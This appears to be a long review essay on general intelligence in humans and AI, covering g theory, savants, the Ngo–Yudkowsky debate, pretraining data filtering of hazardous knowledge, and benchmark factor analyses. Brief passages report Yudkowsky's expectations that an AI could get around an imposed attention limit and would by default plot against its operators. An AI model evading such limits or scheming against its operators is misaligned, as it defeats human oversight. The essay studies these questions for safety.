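Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes the pattern. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) calls the existence of g "presently largely undisputed". That description is fair for the pattern, but psychologists still disagree about the capacity.

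People who think g is a real capacity combine several kinds of evidence. Jensen emphasised that g hardly depends on the choice of tests, and Krakauer reports that g scores extracted from different large test batteries correlate above 0.95. Linda Gottfredson has argued that g predicts health and success at school and work across many occupations and circumstances. Researchers have found a similar factor in mice, which makes it unlikely that schooling or test designers' habits are the whole explanation. Other researchers connect g with a network of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes.

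Genetic studies probably provide the strongest evidence. Procopio and colleagues combined published results for twelve tests, seven taken by British adults and five, on language and reading, taken by children and young adults. They estimated how far the same DNA variants influence scores on different tests. These genetic correlations averaged 0.45, higher than the usual 0.30 between test scores. A single genetic factor accounted for 46.8% of the genetic differences, with loadings from 0.26 for reaction time to 0.92 for verbal and numerical reasoning. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors*, from 2025, linked a similar factor to 15 of 20 other traits. For most of the 20, the researchers saw no need for a separate genetic path to any particular test.

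The twelve-test study also supports the critics, since more than half of the genetic differences (53.2%) were specific to individual tests. Once Procopio and colleagues removed the general factor, the genetic correlations averaged −0.07, and the correlation between a tower puzzle and spelling fell from 0.42 to −0.69. Part of this drop is arithmetic. Removing what the tests share leaves correlations that average close to zero, so if some pairs stay positive, others must be negative. Still, the genetic influences on a planning test and on a learned skill overlap only partly.

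The critics have a reply to each piece of evidence. Thomson's model also predicts that two large batteries will agree about g, because both draw on nearly the whole pool of elements. Genes could influence elements that many tests use, or raise the limit of one ability that then helps the others. If several processes cooperate, one would expect them to involve a network of brain areas. An index can predict success in life without causing anything. Van der Maas and colleagues compare g to two kinds of measurement. When the readings of several thermometers rise and fall together, temperature is the common cause. An economic index only summarizes the state of many businesses, and none of them does well because the index is high. Kovacs and Conway (2019), in *What Is IQ?*, treat IQ as an index of this kind.

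The critics have not ruled out a common cause, and in some sense there almost certainly is one. Illness in childhood or a harmful mutation can affect the whole brain and so lower every score. But the argument from g requires a capacity that people must use to do any demanding task well. After a century of research, researchers still have no agreed account of what such a capacity would be.

### Differences between people and the workings of one mind

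Even a real common cause of the differences between people might not be part of how any one person thinks. Among cars on sale, fast ones tend to have good brakes because expensive cars have better parts throughout. But the engine does not work the brakes, and an engineer could easily build a fast car with terrible ones. The correlation depends on which cars manufacturers have chosen to sell, and we can learn very little from it about how a car works. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* similarly criticizes g theory for treating a measure of differences between people as something at work inside each of them.

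In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) compared differences between people with day-to-day changes within each person. They had 101 young adults do nine tasks on about 100 days each over roughly six months. The tasks tested working memory, memory for recent events, and the speed of comparing letters, numbers or shapes. Across people, the usual general factor appeared. The researchers then checked whether, for each person, a good day on one task was a good day on the others. After they removed the effects of practice, the general factor was much weaker, and speed had almost no connection with it (a loading of −0.06, compared with 0.27 across people). The pattern also varied a lot from person to person. For almost every task, using the correlations between people to predict one person's good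 and bad days would have been no more accurate than guessing that person's average every time.

This means that correlations between people are a poor guide to how one person's abilities are connected. It does not refute psychological g, because a person's g might stay the same for years, and the daily changes would then come from sleep, mood and effort.

Change over longer periods gives a similar result. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which g explained between 35% and 67% of the differences between children at any one time. In one of the studies, 313 children in Cyprus took tests in three successive years. Their g scores were stable, with a correlation of at least 0.7 over two years. But how much a child improved overall in the first year was almost unrelated to how much they improved in the second (a correlation of 0.02).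 Nor did a child's level in one area, such as working memory, reliably predict later progress in another. Measures of change contain a lot of error, which pushes such correlations towards zero, and 313 children are too few to detect the very weak positive effects of one ability on another that mutualism requires. In another of the studies, 155 children had 30 sessions of attention training, and the researchers found no reliable sign that the gains spread to untrained abilities.

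These studies show that we cannot infer from the positive manifold whether planning and an exceptional skill are separate within a person. They do not show that the two are separate. To find out whether a mathematician uses general planning to prove theorems, researchers would have to study how mathematicians prove them.

### How uneven a person can be

Whatever its cause, a correlation limits how often people have very uneven abilities. The usual way to calculate the limit is to assume that two abilities follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. If they correlate at *r*, people who are 4 standard deviations above average on the first will average 4*r* on the second, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

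With *r* = 0.5, they average 2 on the second ability, with a spread of 0.87. About 2 in a million of them would score at least 2 standard deviations below the population average, which is 4 points, or 4.6 spreads, below their own average. With *r* = 0.2, their average is only 0.8, and the proportion rises to about 2 in a thousand.

| Correlation between the two abilities | Expected score on the second | Chance of being below average on it | Chance of being at least 2 below average |
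|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 23 in 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 21% | 2 in 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 10% | 4 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1% | 2 in a million |

In a world of eight billion people, about 250,000 would be at least 4 standard deviations above average on any one ability. If that ability had a correlation of 0.2 with a second one, several hundred of these people would be at least 2 standard deviations below average on the second. At a correlation of 0.5, there would probably be nobody like this. Milder unevenness is common. At the typical correlation of 0.3, one in ten of these exceptional people would be below average on the second ability.

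The answer therefore depends heavily on how strongly planning correlates with the skill in question, and nobody has a good estimate of that for real planning, as opposed to tower puzzles. It also depends on how much the skill draws on g. In Spearman's model, someone with low g could be brilliant at a skill that depends little on g, but practically never at one that depends on it heavily. For example, someone 2 standard deviations below average in g who scores 4 above average on a test with a g loading of 0.8 needs a specific ability more than 9 standard deviations above average, which no one will ever have. With a loading of 0.3, they need a specific ability about 4.8 above average, which roughly one person in a million has.

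A specific skill may also help people more when they have less g. Bardach and colleagues tested whether being good at one subject made more difference to children with low g than to children with high g. It did in 23 of 34 comparisons, though the effects were small. The study used ordinary school and laboratory tests, so its results show that a specific skill can partly make up for low general ability, but not that it can make someone a top performer.

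Savants may not fit the calculation, because the normal model describes a population in which many small influences add up in the same way for everyone. Savants come largely from atypical groups, such as autistic people and people with brain damage, in whom a single cause may have greatly lowered some abilities without affecting others. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a condition that lowers the second ability by 3 standard deviations and does not affect the first. If the correlation was originally 0.5, the chance of the extreme combination rises from 2 in a million to about 120 in a million. Yet the correlation in the whole population falls only from 0.500 to 0.498, a change too small to detect in an ordinary study.

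Practice makes the model fit even less well. Hardly anyone tries to learn the weekdays of thousands of dates, so a person who does will be far above average at it without having a comparably rare ability.

### Weaker correlations at high ability

Spearman also noticed that test scores correlated less strongly among typical children than among children with special educational needs. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If it is right, very able people are more uneven in their abilities than the calculation suggests.

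Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a century of research and found that both correlations and g loadings fall as ability rises. The effect is modest. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports on 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, grouped by verbal reasoning score. A single component accounted for 36.2% of the variance in seven other tests among the high scorers and 43.6% among the low scorers. By the formula given earlier, these shares imply average correlations of about 0.26 and 0.34. The difference still matters at the extremes. As a rough guide, the normal model gives the very uneven combination a chance of 8 in 10,000 at the lower correlation and 2 in 10,000 at the higher.

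Not everyone finds the effect. Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) report in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* that only a little over half of the studies in that meta-analysis directly confirmed it. Arden and Plomin (2007) tested British twins at seven, nine and ten for *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*. The single component explained more of the variation in scores among the less able children at every age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Bardach and colleagues did find the effect in most of their tests, with 26 of 34 estimates in the expected direction.

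Testing itself could also produce the pattern. A test with many easy questions and few hard ones separates weak candidates well but strong ones badly, which makes the correlations among strong candidates too low. Korneev and colleagues simulated scores with a real effect, scores from tests like this, and scores from a skewed selection of people. Their statistical method could not clearly distinguish the real effect from the other two. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, suggest another cause. Someone who is ill, bored or struggling with the language will do badly on every test that day, which makes low scores correlate across tests whatever the structure of ability.

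If the effect is real, process overlap theory offers an explanation. People with weak executive processes score low on all the tests because the same weakness limits them each time, while people with strong executive processes can still differ in their other abilities. On that reading, the effect makes a brilliant mathematician more likely to be mediocre at languages, but it does not make savants with a low IQ more likely, because abilities are most strongly correlated at the low end of the range.

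## Which findings about human minds carry over to machines

A finding about people applies to a machine only as far as the same cause affects the machine. The calendar repeats every 28 years regardless of who or what studies it, so a neural network trained on dates could use the same regularity that shapes calendar savants' memory. People make more arithmetic mistakes when they are tired because their bodies need sleep, so that finding doesn't apply to a calculator. The findings on savants, experts, patients and g probably stem partly from the tasks and partly from the human brain, and psychologists disagree about how much each contributes.

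Even where machines share the cause, a single human case can only show that a combination of traits is possible. If one person had an outstanding skill and very poor planning, we would know that one kind of mind can have both, but not how often training would produce such a mind. Researchers find extreme cases among billions of people, whereas a developer trains only a few large models, but the developer can try to make a model's abilities uneven on purpose.

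### Traits that occur together in people

In people, understanding the world goes together with wanting things from it and planning how to get them. Ngo thought that an AI could understand the world much better than we do and still be much less inclined to pursue goals in it, because AI training lacks the pressures to survive and gain power that linked understanding and goal-seeking in us. He suggested that emotions and reward signals left over from those pressures drive human ambition. He thought that people without them would be much safer but not much worse at recognising patterns.

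He called the genome's inability to pass on much knowledge the genomic bottleneck, and argued that if it had been wider, individual people would have been much worse at tasks that were new to them. Training a network involves no such bottleneck, because what the network learns is stored directly in its weights (its internal numbers), which every copy starts with. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck helps to explain why humans generalise. But the difference is one of degree, because a network can't memorise everything in its training data either, so training still favours patterns that cover many cases.

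Ngo and Yudkowsky also both argued from the fact that evolution hardly ever selected people for doing science. Ngo inferred that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world, since evolution has had far longer to improve our skill at gaining power. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought that people who don't know what the two tasks have in common will overestimate how much easier it is. His remark that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex" relies on the same fact about evolution. If we evolved no abilities specifically for science or engineering, we must do both with abilities that were selected for other purposes.

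By the rule about causes, this shows that general abilities are sufficient for science, but not that they are necessary. People use general reasoning to prove theorems partly because they evolved no other ability that would do the job. A network trained on theorems from the start might develop more specialised abilities.

Yudkowsky had two better replies. The first was that the tasks themselves require goals. Mathematicians set out to prove smaller theorems on the way to the one they want, and scientists have to infer hidden causes from what they observe. Any system that does such work has to handle these steps somehow, whatever its history. Ngo thought that mathematics was still much more about recognising patterns than running a company is, because a company's leader needs motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods. Yudkowsky's second reply used a small example from machines,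 so it needed no analogy with people. He said he would have liked to predict that a shallow language model could learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, had already shown that the two abilities were very close.

Yudkowsky also thought that learning more about how minds work would predictably move people towards his view. Ngo gave his own change of mind as a counterexample. He had at first found it fairly convincing that AI would improve suddenly because humans had suddenly overtaken other apes. The details made him less convinced, because a sharp change in culture had caused part of the human jump, and AI training will not repeat that change. Yudkowsky replied that AI has its own advantages, because a developer can run more and more of an AI, while nobody can enlarge a brain or join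 several together. Both applied the rule about causes but disagreed about which causes mattered most.

### The specialised chimpanzee

Yudkowsky guessed that the research ability of narrow AI would stall below even that of a "village idiot". He took Ngo's view to imply that specialised training in science could make a mind with only a chimpanzee's general intelligence a better scientist than the villager. He found it hard to imagine such a mind making progress in new areas of science, though he did not rule it out. A superintelligence, for example, could give a chimpanzee specialist knowledge that the animal was not intelligent enough to learn for itself.

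A chimpanzee is a better test of the dispute than a savant. If a village idiot is a damaged general intelligence, as Yudkowsky suspected, the person's weaknesses come from the damage and their remaining strengths come from a human brain that is otherwise built to be general. Neither explanation applies to a network that has never been general. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo really wanted something like "Homo erectus but it has language".

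Ngo offered to replace the village idiot with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence, and he and Yudkowsky tried to design an experiment with GPT-3. Ngo suggested giving such people an economics textbook for a month and then asking them questions such as whether inflation rises when a government prints money. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned economics from a textbook. He said a fairer comparison would have the person read a thousand arguments about inflation on Reddit and practise writing similar ones until they sounded real.

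Yudkowsky said that a later model might debate a professor of economics competently by repeating points it had read, and still be unable to do science. To persuade him, it would have to make good arguments that no professor had made before. Ngo thought this a very high standard, since most professors may never have met it. Comparing scores is not enough to settle the question. When a person explains inflation well, we assume that they understood something and could apply it elsewhere, but a model could give the same answer for a different reason.

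### Savant systems and strange intelligence

In *The Global Brain Argument*, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss at length, Schneider compares AI with savants in their pattern of abilities, not its cause. She treats savant systems as one kind of "hyperintelligent" AI and superintelligence, which exceeds people at virtually everything, as another. She notes that chatbots are already much more general than a chess program. But to make one match an ordinary person on ordinary tasks, developers would have to make it worse at the things it does best. AI may therefore never go through a humanlike stage, and anyone who expects that stage as a warning of superintelligence could be caught off guard.

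Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are so many possible goals and environments that any way of weighting them is arbitrary. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one would give a very different figure. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI is unlike us, as an octopus's intelligence is stranger to us than a dog's.

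Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish between acting like a person and doing so by the same mechanism. Image classifiers, which label the contents of pictures, usually agree with people, yet a change too slight for a person to notice can make one confuse two quite different objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, to critics' conclusion that the classifiers understand nothing. If that explanation is right, a classifier can give the same answers as a person in thousands of cases while reaching them differently.

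This view gives limited support to the argument that skill and planning can dissociate. It makes uneven AI likely in general but doesn't identify which abilities will dissociate. Abilities can also depend on one another even when no single scale ranks them. There is no uncontroversial way to rank a sprinter against a gymnast, but everyone who can sprint can also jog, and planning and engineering might be related in the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that human savants challenge the "naive" assumption that strength in one area tends to go with strength in others. For people, that claim is too strong, because scores on different tests clearly correlate.

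Their view weakens analogies between chatbots and people, whether they draw on savants or on g. A chatbot may resemble a savant in its strengths and weaknesses, but it lacks a savant's history of obsession and practice.

But they may overstate how foreign language models are, because these models learn from text that people wrote. Much of that text describes people making plans and guessing what others will do. Yudkowsky thought that predicting such text would push an AI towards modelling other minds earlier than it otherwise would. A machine could therefore pick up human habits from its training data, even though it has no human genes or upbringing. To that extent machines do share a cause with people, and traits that occur together in human writing may also occur together in a model.

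Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. A model that miscounts the letters in a word may still be good at planning, so its failures on easy tasks are weak evidence that it is safe.

### What survives from each kind of human evidence

The table applies the rule to the four kinds of human evidence.

| Evidence | What it shows in people | Likely cause | Do machines share the cause? | What still follows for AI |
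|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savants | People with a low measured IQ can be outstanding at calendars, art or music | Long, obsessive practice on regular material, sometimes with unusual perception or memory, while other people arrange daily life | Largely: developers can supply practice, quick feedback and a fixed goal | A system could master a closed, regular task with little planning; research and strategy are another matter |
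| Experts | Practice in one field rarely improves performance in distant ones | Experts store patterns specific to their field, and nobody has time to master many fields | Partly: networks store patterns too, but one network can practise many fields, and it does not start with a general mind | Narrow training need not produce broad skill; how much general ability a hard field requires remains unknown |
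| Frontal patients | Adults can lose control of open-ended work and keep much of their knowledge | Injury to a brain that had already learned its skills | Only if someone damages or alters a trained system | A skill can outlast the loss of planning; training may still need planning to produce it |
| g | People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others | Disputed: a common capacity, shared processes, abilities that help one another grow, or genes and health that affect the whole brain | Not genes or health; perhaps the others, if they come from the tasks | A demanding task may bring other abilities with it, but human correlations can't tell us how often |

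The evidence from savants carries over best to machines, but mainly for closed tasks. It is least needed there, because chess programs showed long ago that a machine can beat everyone at such a task and do nothing else. The table gives no firm support to either side on open-ended work.

Experts are a poor model for AI partly because some of their narrowness comes from the length of a human life. A surgeon who spends twenty years in the operating theatre cannot spend the same twenty years learning law. A large network does not have this limit. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) on hundreds of kinds of task at once (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Developers who want a narrow system have to choose to make one, and broad systems are often more profitable.

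The most useful question about g is whether the links between abilities come from the tasks themselves. According to the theory of mutualism, for example, vocabulary helps a child reason. Learning words should help a network reason too if this happens because reasoning problems are full of words, but not if it happens because teachers give more attention to children with large vocabularies. Psychologists can seldom separate such explanations in people, but AI developers can remove the examples of one ability from a network's training data and measure how much of that ability still develops.

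### Leaving a skill out of training

AI developers leave a subject out of one model's training and compare that model with one trained on everything, mostly to prevent misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This experiment has no close human counterpart, because nobody can teach a child everything except medicine and compare the child with an identical twin who had the full education.

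O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch after removing documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. The models did badly on questions about the missing material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also kept the ability to work with the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a smaller effect from removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities.

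A harder test is to remove one field of knowledge and keep a closely related one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to produce models that knew biology but not medicine. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing single tokens, since an article about farming may contain a sentence about disease, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, had picked up basic French from scraps quoted in English documents. With either method, their largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Removing tokens slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

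Rathi and Radford found that filtering medicine out of the training data set larger models back more than smaller ones, even though larger models might be expected to work out more of the missing field from related ones. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. After document filtering, it was about a 30th. These results count against the idea that closely related abilities always arrive together. But the largest model had 1.8 billion weights, less than a thousandth as many as Moonshot's, and medicine includes many facts that nobody could deduce from biology.

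*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes another approach, which directs what a network learns about a sensitive field during training into a separate module that the developer can later remove. The method separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and the separation improved in larger models, up to 5 billion weights. Anthropic notes that nobody has tried the method on a frontier model, and that the tests measured how well the networks predicted text, not whether they could do real tasks. It also warns that some dangerous skills may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

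Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured such entanglement in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained networks on protein sequences instead of text, and for some networks they left out all proteins from viruses. In one test, the networks predicted how mutations affect a protein, and were scored on how well their ranking of the mutations correlated with laboratory results. As the networks grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the ordinary networks and by 0.071, or 36% as much, in those trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both kinds of network improved equally.

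So about a third of the improvement on viruses came from learning about other living things, though the margin of error is wide (13% to 60%). This skill depended partly on training in related subjects, whereas the result for medicine was all or nothing on the exam questions. Nearly all the clear damage was to performance on retroviruses, and for influenza's family the filtered network did almost as well as the ordinary one.

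### Hacking and ordinary programming

Hacking is probably harder to separate from useful skills than virology is. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it also knows much about how to break it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering training data can limit a skill like this and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data.

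Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a partial answer. Maier recounts that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company did more training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both before releasing the model, but kept ordinary programming tasks. In its own test, the model had to take control of software such as the Linux kernel by exploiting recently disclosed flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

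| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3. It also stayed close to the best models at programming, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. We would expect this if hacking is mostly programming, and it favours Yudkowsky's view that training on one task can produce unwanted abilities at another.

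This comparison is harder to interpret than the ones where biology or medicine was filtered out. Kimi K3.1 Pro starts from the same base as K3, and Moonshot cut the security material in the later stages of training. The released model may therefore have kept security knowledge that K3 had already acquired, and further programming practice may have taught it to use that knowledge. Finding out how much hacking ability comes from programming alone would require training a model of this size from scratch without any security material.

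K3 itself had been weak at hacking. TechInformed reports that in tests by British and American government institutes, it never achieved full control in 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the strongest American models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the American standards agency. The Decoder connects these results with an American official's allegation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If that is true, K3 might have copied Fable's general skills without seeing many examples of hacking. Such a gap can close quickly, as the released K3.1 Pro shows.

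### Relearning, and why planning is harder to remove

Leaving material out of training has a more lasting effect than suppressing a skill afterwards. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to retrain their filtered models on the missing subject, the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. The difference resembles the one between a person who never learned a skill and a patient who lost access to it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by adjusting models at intervals during training to make them worse at medical text. To catch up with an ordinary model, a billion-weight model treated this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only had such text left out of its training.

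Even so, a model that lacks knowledge of a field can usually learn it. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of their networks' lost performance on viruses by training them on the missing proteins. This training cost about 80 dollars even for the largest network. A system built to be narrow may therefore not stay narrow once other people can train it.

None of these experiments removed a model's general ability to plan. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Planning is probably more like these tendencies. Recipes, emails, novels and computer programs all contain examples of people choosing steps towards a goal, and a filter that removed them all would leave very little to learn from. The experiments also produced models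 that could do nearly everything except one thing, whereas a weak pivotal act would need a model that is outstanding at one thing and lacks the general ability to plan.

Ngo suggested training AIs only in situations where a long attention span brings no advantage, so that they never develop one. Yudkowsky thought limiting how much an AI can attend to was a sensible precaution, but not enough to make it safe. Traces of earlier events could remain in what the AI could still see, and it could use them to get around the limit.

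Yudkowsky also considered building an AI without one part of planning, the ability to predict how people will react. If an AI never had to model other minds during training, it might become a superhuman engineer that was worse than a chimpanzee at understanding its operators. He thought this could be part of a larger plan, but that the AI's general intelligence might still extend to modeling minds. Even if it did not, he expected that the AI would by default plot openly to kill its operators.

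## Whether AI systems have a general factor of their own

Leaving a subject out of a model's training to see which other abilities suffer is expensive, and researchers have done it for only a few subjects. Comparing existing models is cheaper. Models take the place of people, and benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks on which developers score their models, replace mental tests. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, machines have a positive manifold too, and the statistical methods that produce g for people will produce a general factor for AI.

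### How strong the factor is

The first study with a large sample was *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies of one another, so they removed models that were too similar, which left 591. The twelve tests covered mathematics, history, law, health, reading and common sense. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, well above the 40 to 50% usually found in humans.

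The tests explain part of this difference. Benchmarks can be very long (one of these had over 10,000 questions) and models don't get tired, so their scores contain less of the random error that weakens correlations between human tests. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The battery was also narrow. Three of its twelve scores measured knowledge of slightly different subjects and correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, and near-duplicates like these enlarge a general factor.

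Later studies with newer models and harder tests found a factor at least as strong. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026. Of the 421 qualifying entries, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance among them. Some entries are the same model with different thinking times, so there are fewer than 96 separate models. The pattern extends to tests that involve images. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), the first component of twelve tests of understanding the physical world accounted for 55% of the variance and ranked models almost exactly as general benchmarks did.

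Researchers agree less about the narrower factors below the general one. Zhu notes that one earlier team found three factors among 29 models and another found eight among 60, partly because they used different rules for deciding when a factor counts. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues compared six possible structures for the abilities of more than 4,000 models and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The structure in which every benchmark measures an unrelated ability fitted worst. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability score, which predicts most benchmark results well, but it also reports a second dimension called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it, often Anthropic's Claude models, are strong at programming and weak at vision and mathematics.

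### Whether the factor is weakening

To look for changes over time, Krakauer divided models released since 2019 into four periods and compared their scores on four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
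| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks the factor peaked while every company was building larger models of the same kind, so all their abilities rose together. He thinks it fell as companies began to specialise, especially with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

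The 64% comes from four models. Krakauer also ran the analysis on randomly shuffled scores, and with seven models the first component exceeded 64% about one time in twenty. With four models that would happen more often, so the last row is compatible with no general factor. Four models are also too few to show that the factor has weakened. The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, could have happened because models were approaching full marks on old benchmarks, rather than because they were specialising. Near full marks, the differences that remain are largely noise, so the correlations fall, as they do with any restriction of range. The 79% that Zhu found in 2026, on newer benchmarks, shows no sign of a continuing decline, though Zhu's sample spans a wider range of ability, which raises the figure.

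Krakauer also argues that there are trade-offs beneath the general factor. After he removed it from a set of five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, but that average is not evidence that a model gets better at programming at the expense of knowledge. The five benchmarks contributed about equally to the factor, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. If the leftovers also vary by similar amounts, their correlations will average −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59), are more informative.

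### Explanations without a shared faculty

Several things could each make models' benchmark scores correlate even if the abilities inside each model were quite separate. A developer with more money can usually improve every score at once. Larger networks predict all kinds of text better, and later models benefit from discoveries made on earlier ones. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at and work on them all together.

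Researchers can adjust for size and release date by predicting each score from them and analysing what is left. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adjusted for size in this way across 4,395 models, using 19 sets of puzzles such as tracking shuffled objects and spotting sarcasm.

| Study | Adjustment for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
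| Kearns | Size | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |

So size and date explain part of the factor, but much of it remains. With nineteen tests that correlate at 0.48, the first component would still explain about 51% of the variance, roughly the same as in humans.

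Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a proxy for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. When Kearns took size into account and let scores rise along an S-shaped curve, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But using the curve without size gave almost the same result, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split seems to come from the curve and to have little to do with size. Ilić and Gignac had also found that size accounted for only about a quarter of the differences in models' scores on their factor, with most of the gains below ten billion parameters.

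Adjusting for size may also remove too much. If a bigger network is better at everything because it has learned more general ways of reasoning, then adjusting for size also removes the effects of that shared ability. Zhu makes a similar point about adjusting for release date, since later models really are better.

Nobody has controlled for shared training data or for developers' work on popular benchmarks. Shared ancestry is also hard to control for. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few original models, so thousands of entries contain far fewer independent cases than thousands of people would. Like g, the factor also can't show how abilities are connected inside a single system.

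### Which systems the studies leave out

A correlation also depends on which systems researchers include. If three general models score 20, 50 and 80 on one test and 30, 55 and 85 on another, the correlation is above 0.99. Adding two narrow systems, one that scores 95 on the first test and 0 on the second and another with the reverse scores, changes the correlation to about −0.46.

| System | First test | Second test |
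|---|---|---|
| General model A | 20 | 30 |
| General model B | 50 | 55 |
| General model C | 80 | 85 |
| Narrow system D | 95 | 0 |
| Narrow system E | 0 | 95 |

Across all five systems, the correlation between the two tests is about −0.46, although the general models have not changed. The first component still accounts for 73% of the variance, but it now separates systems that are good at the first test from systems that are good at the second. A large first component is therefore a general factor only if every test contributes to it in the same direction.

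The correlation also depends on how many systems of each kind are included. With a hundred copies of each general model, the same two narrow systems would lower the correlation only to about 0.95. A leaderboard with hundreds of chatbots and two specialists would therefore show a strong general factor, even if the specialists were the best in the world at their tasks.

None of these studies include specialist systems such as chess engines and protein-structure predictors, because those systems cannot attempt a history exam or write a computer program. People who take part in research on g can at least attempt every test, but the only AI systems that can attempt every benchmark are those that developers built to be general. The studies therefore exclude the systems that the dispute is about.

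Studies sometimes include less extreme specialists, and their specialisation is detectable in the results. *BenchScope* (2026) analyses the individual tasks within a programming benchmark and finds that the second component separates models built for programming from general ones. This component accounts for only 3.8% of the variance, but the first accounts for only 16.5%, because results on single tasks are very noisy.

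### Measuring how general one system is

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a measure of generality that does not depend on which other systems are in the sample. They arrange tasks by difficulty and record what share of them a system solves at each level. A system is more capable the more it solves overall, and perfectly general if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond.

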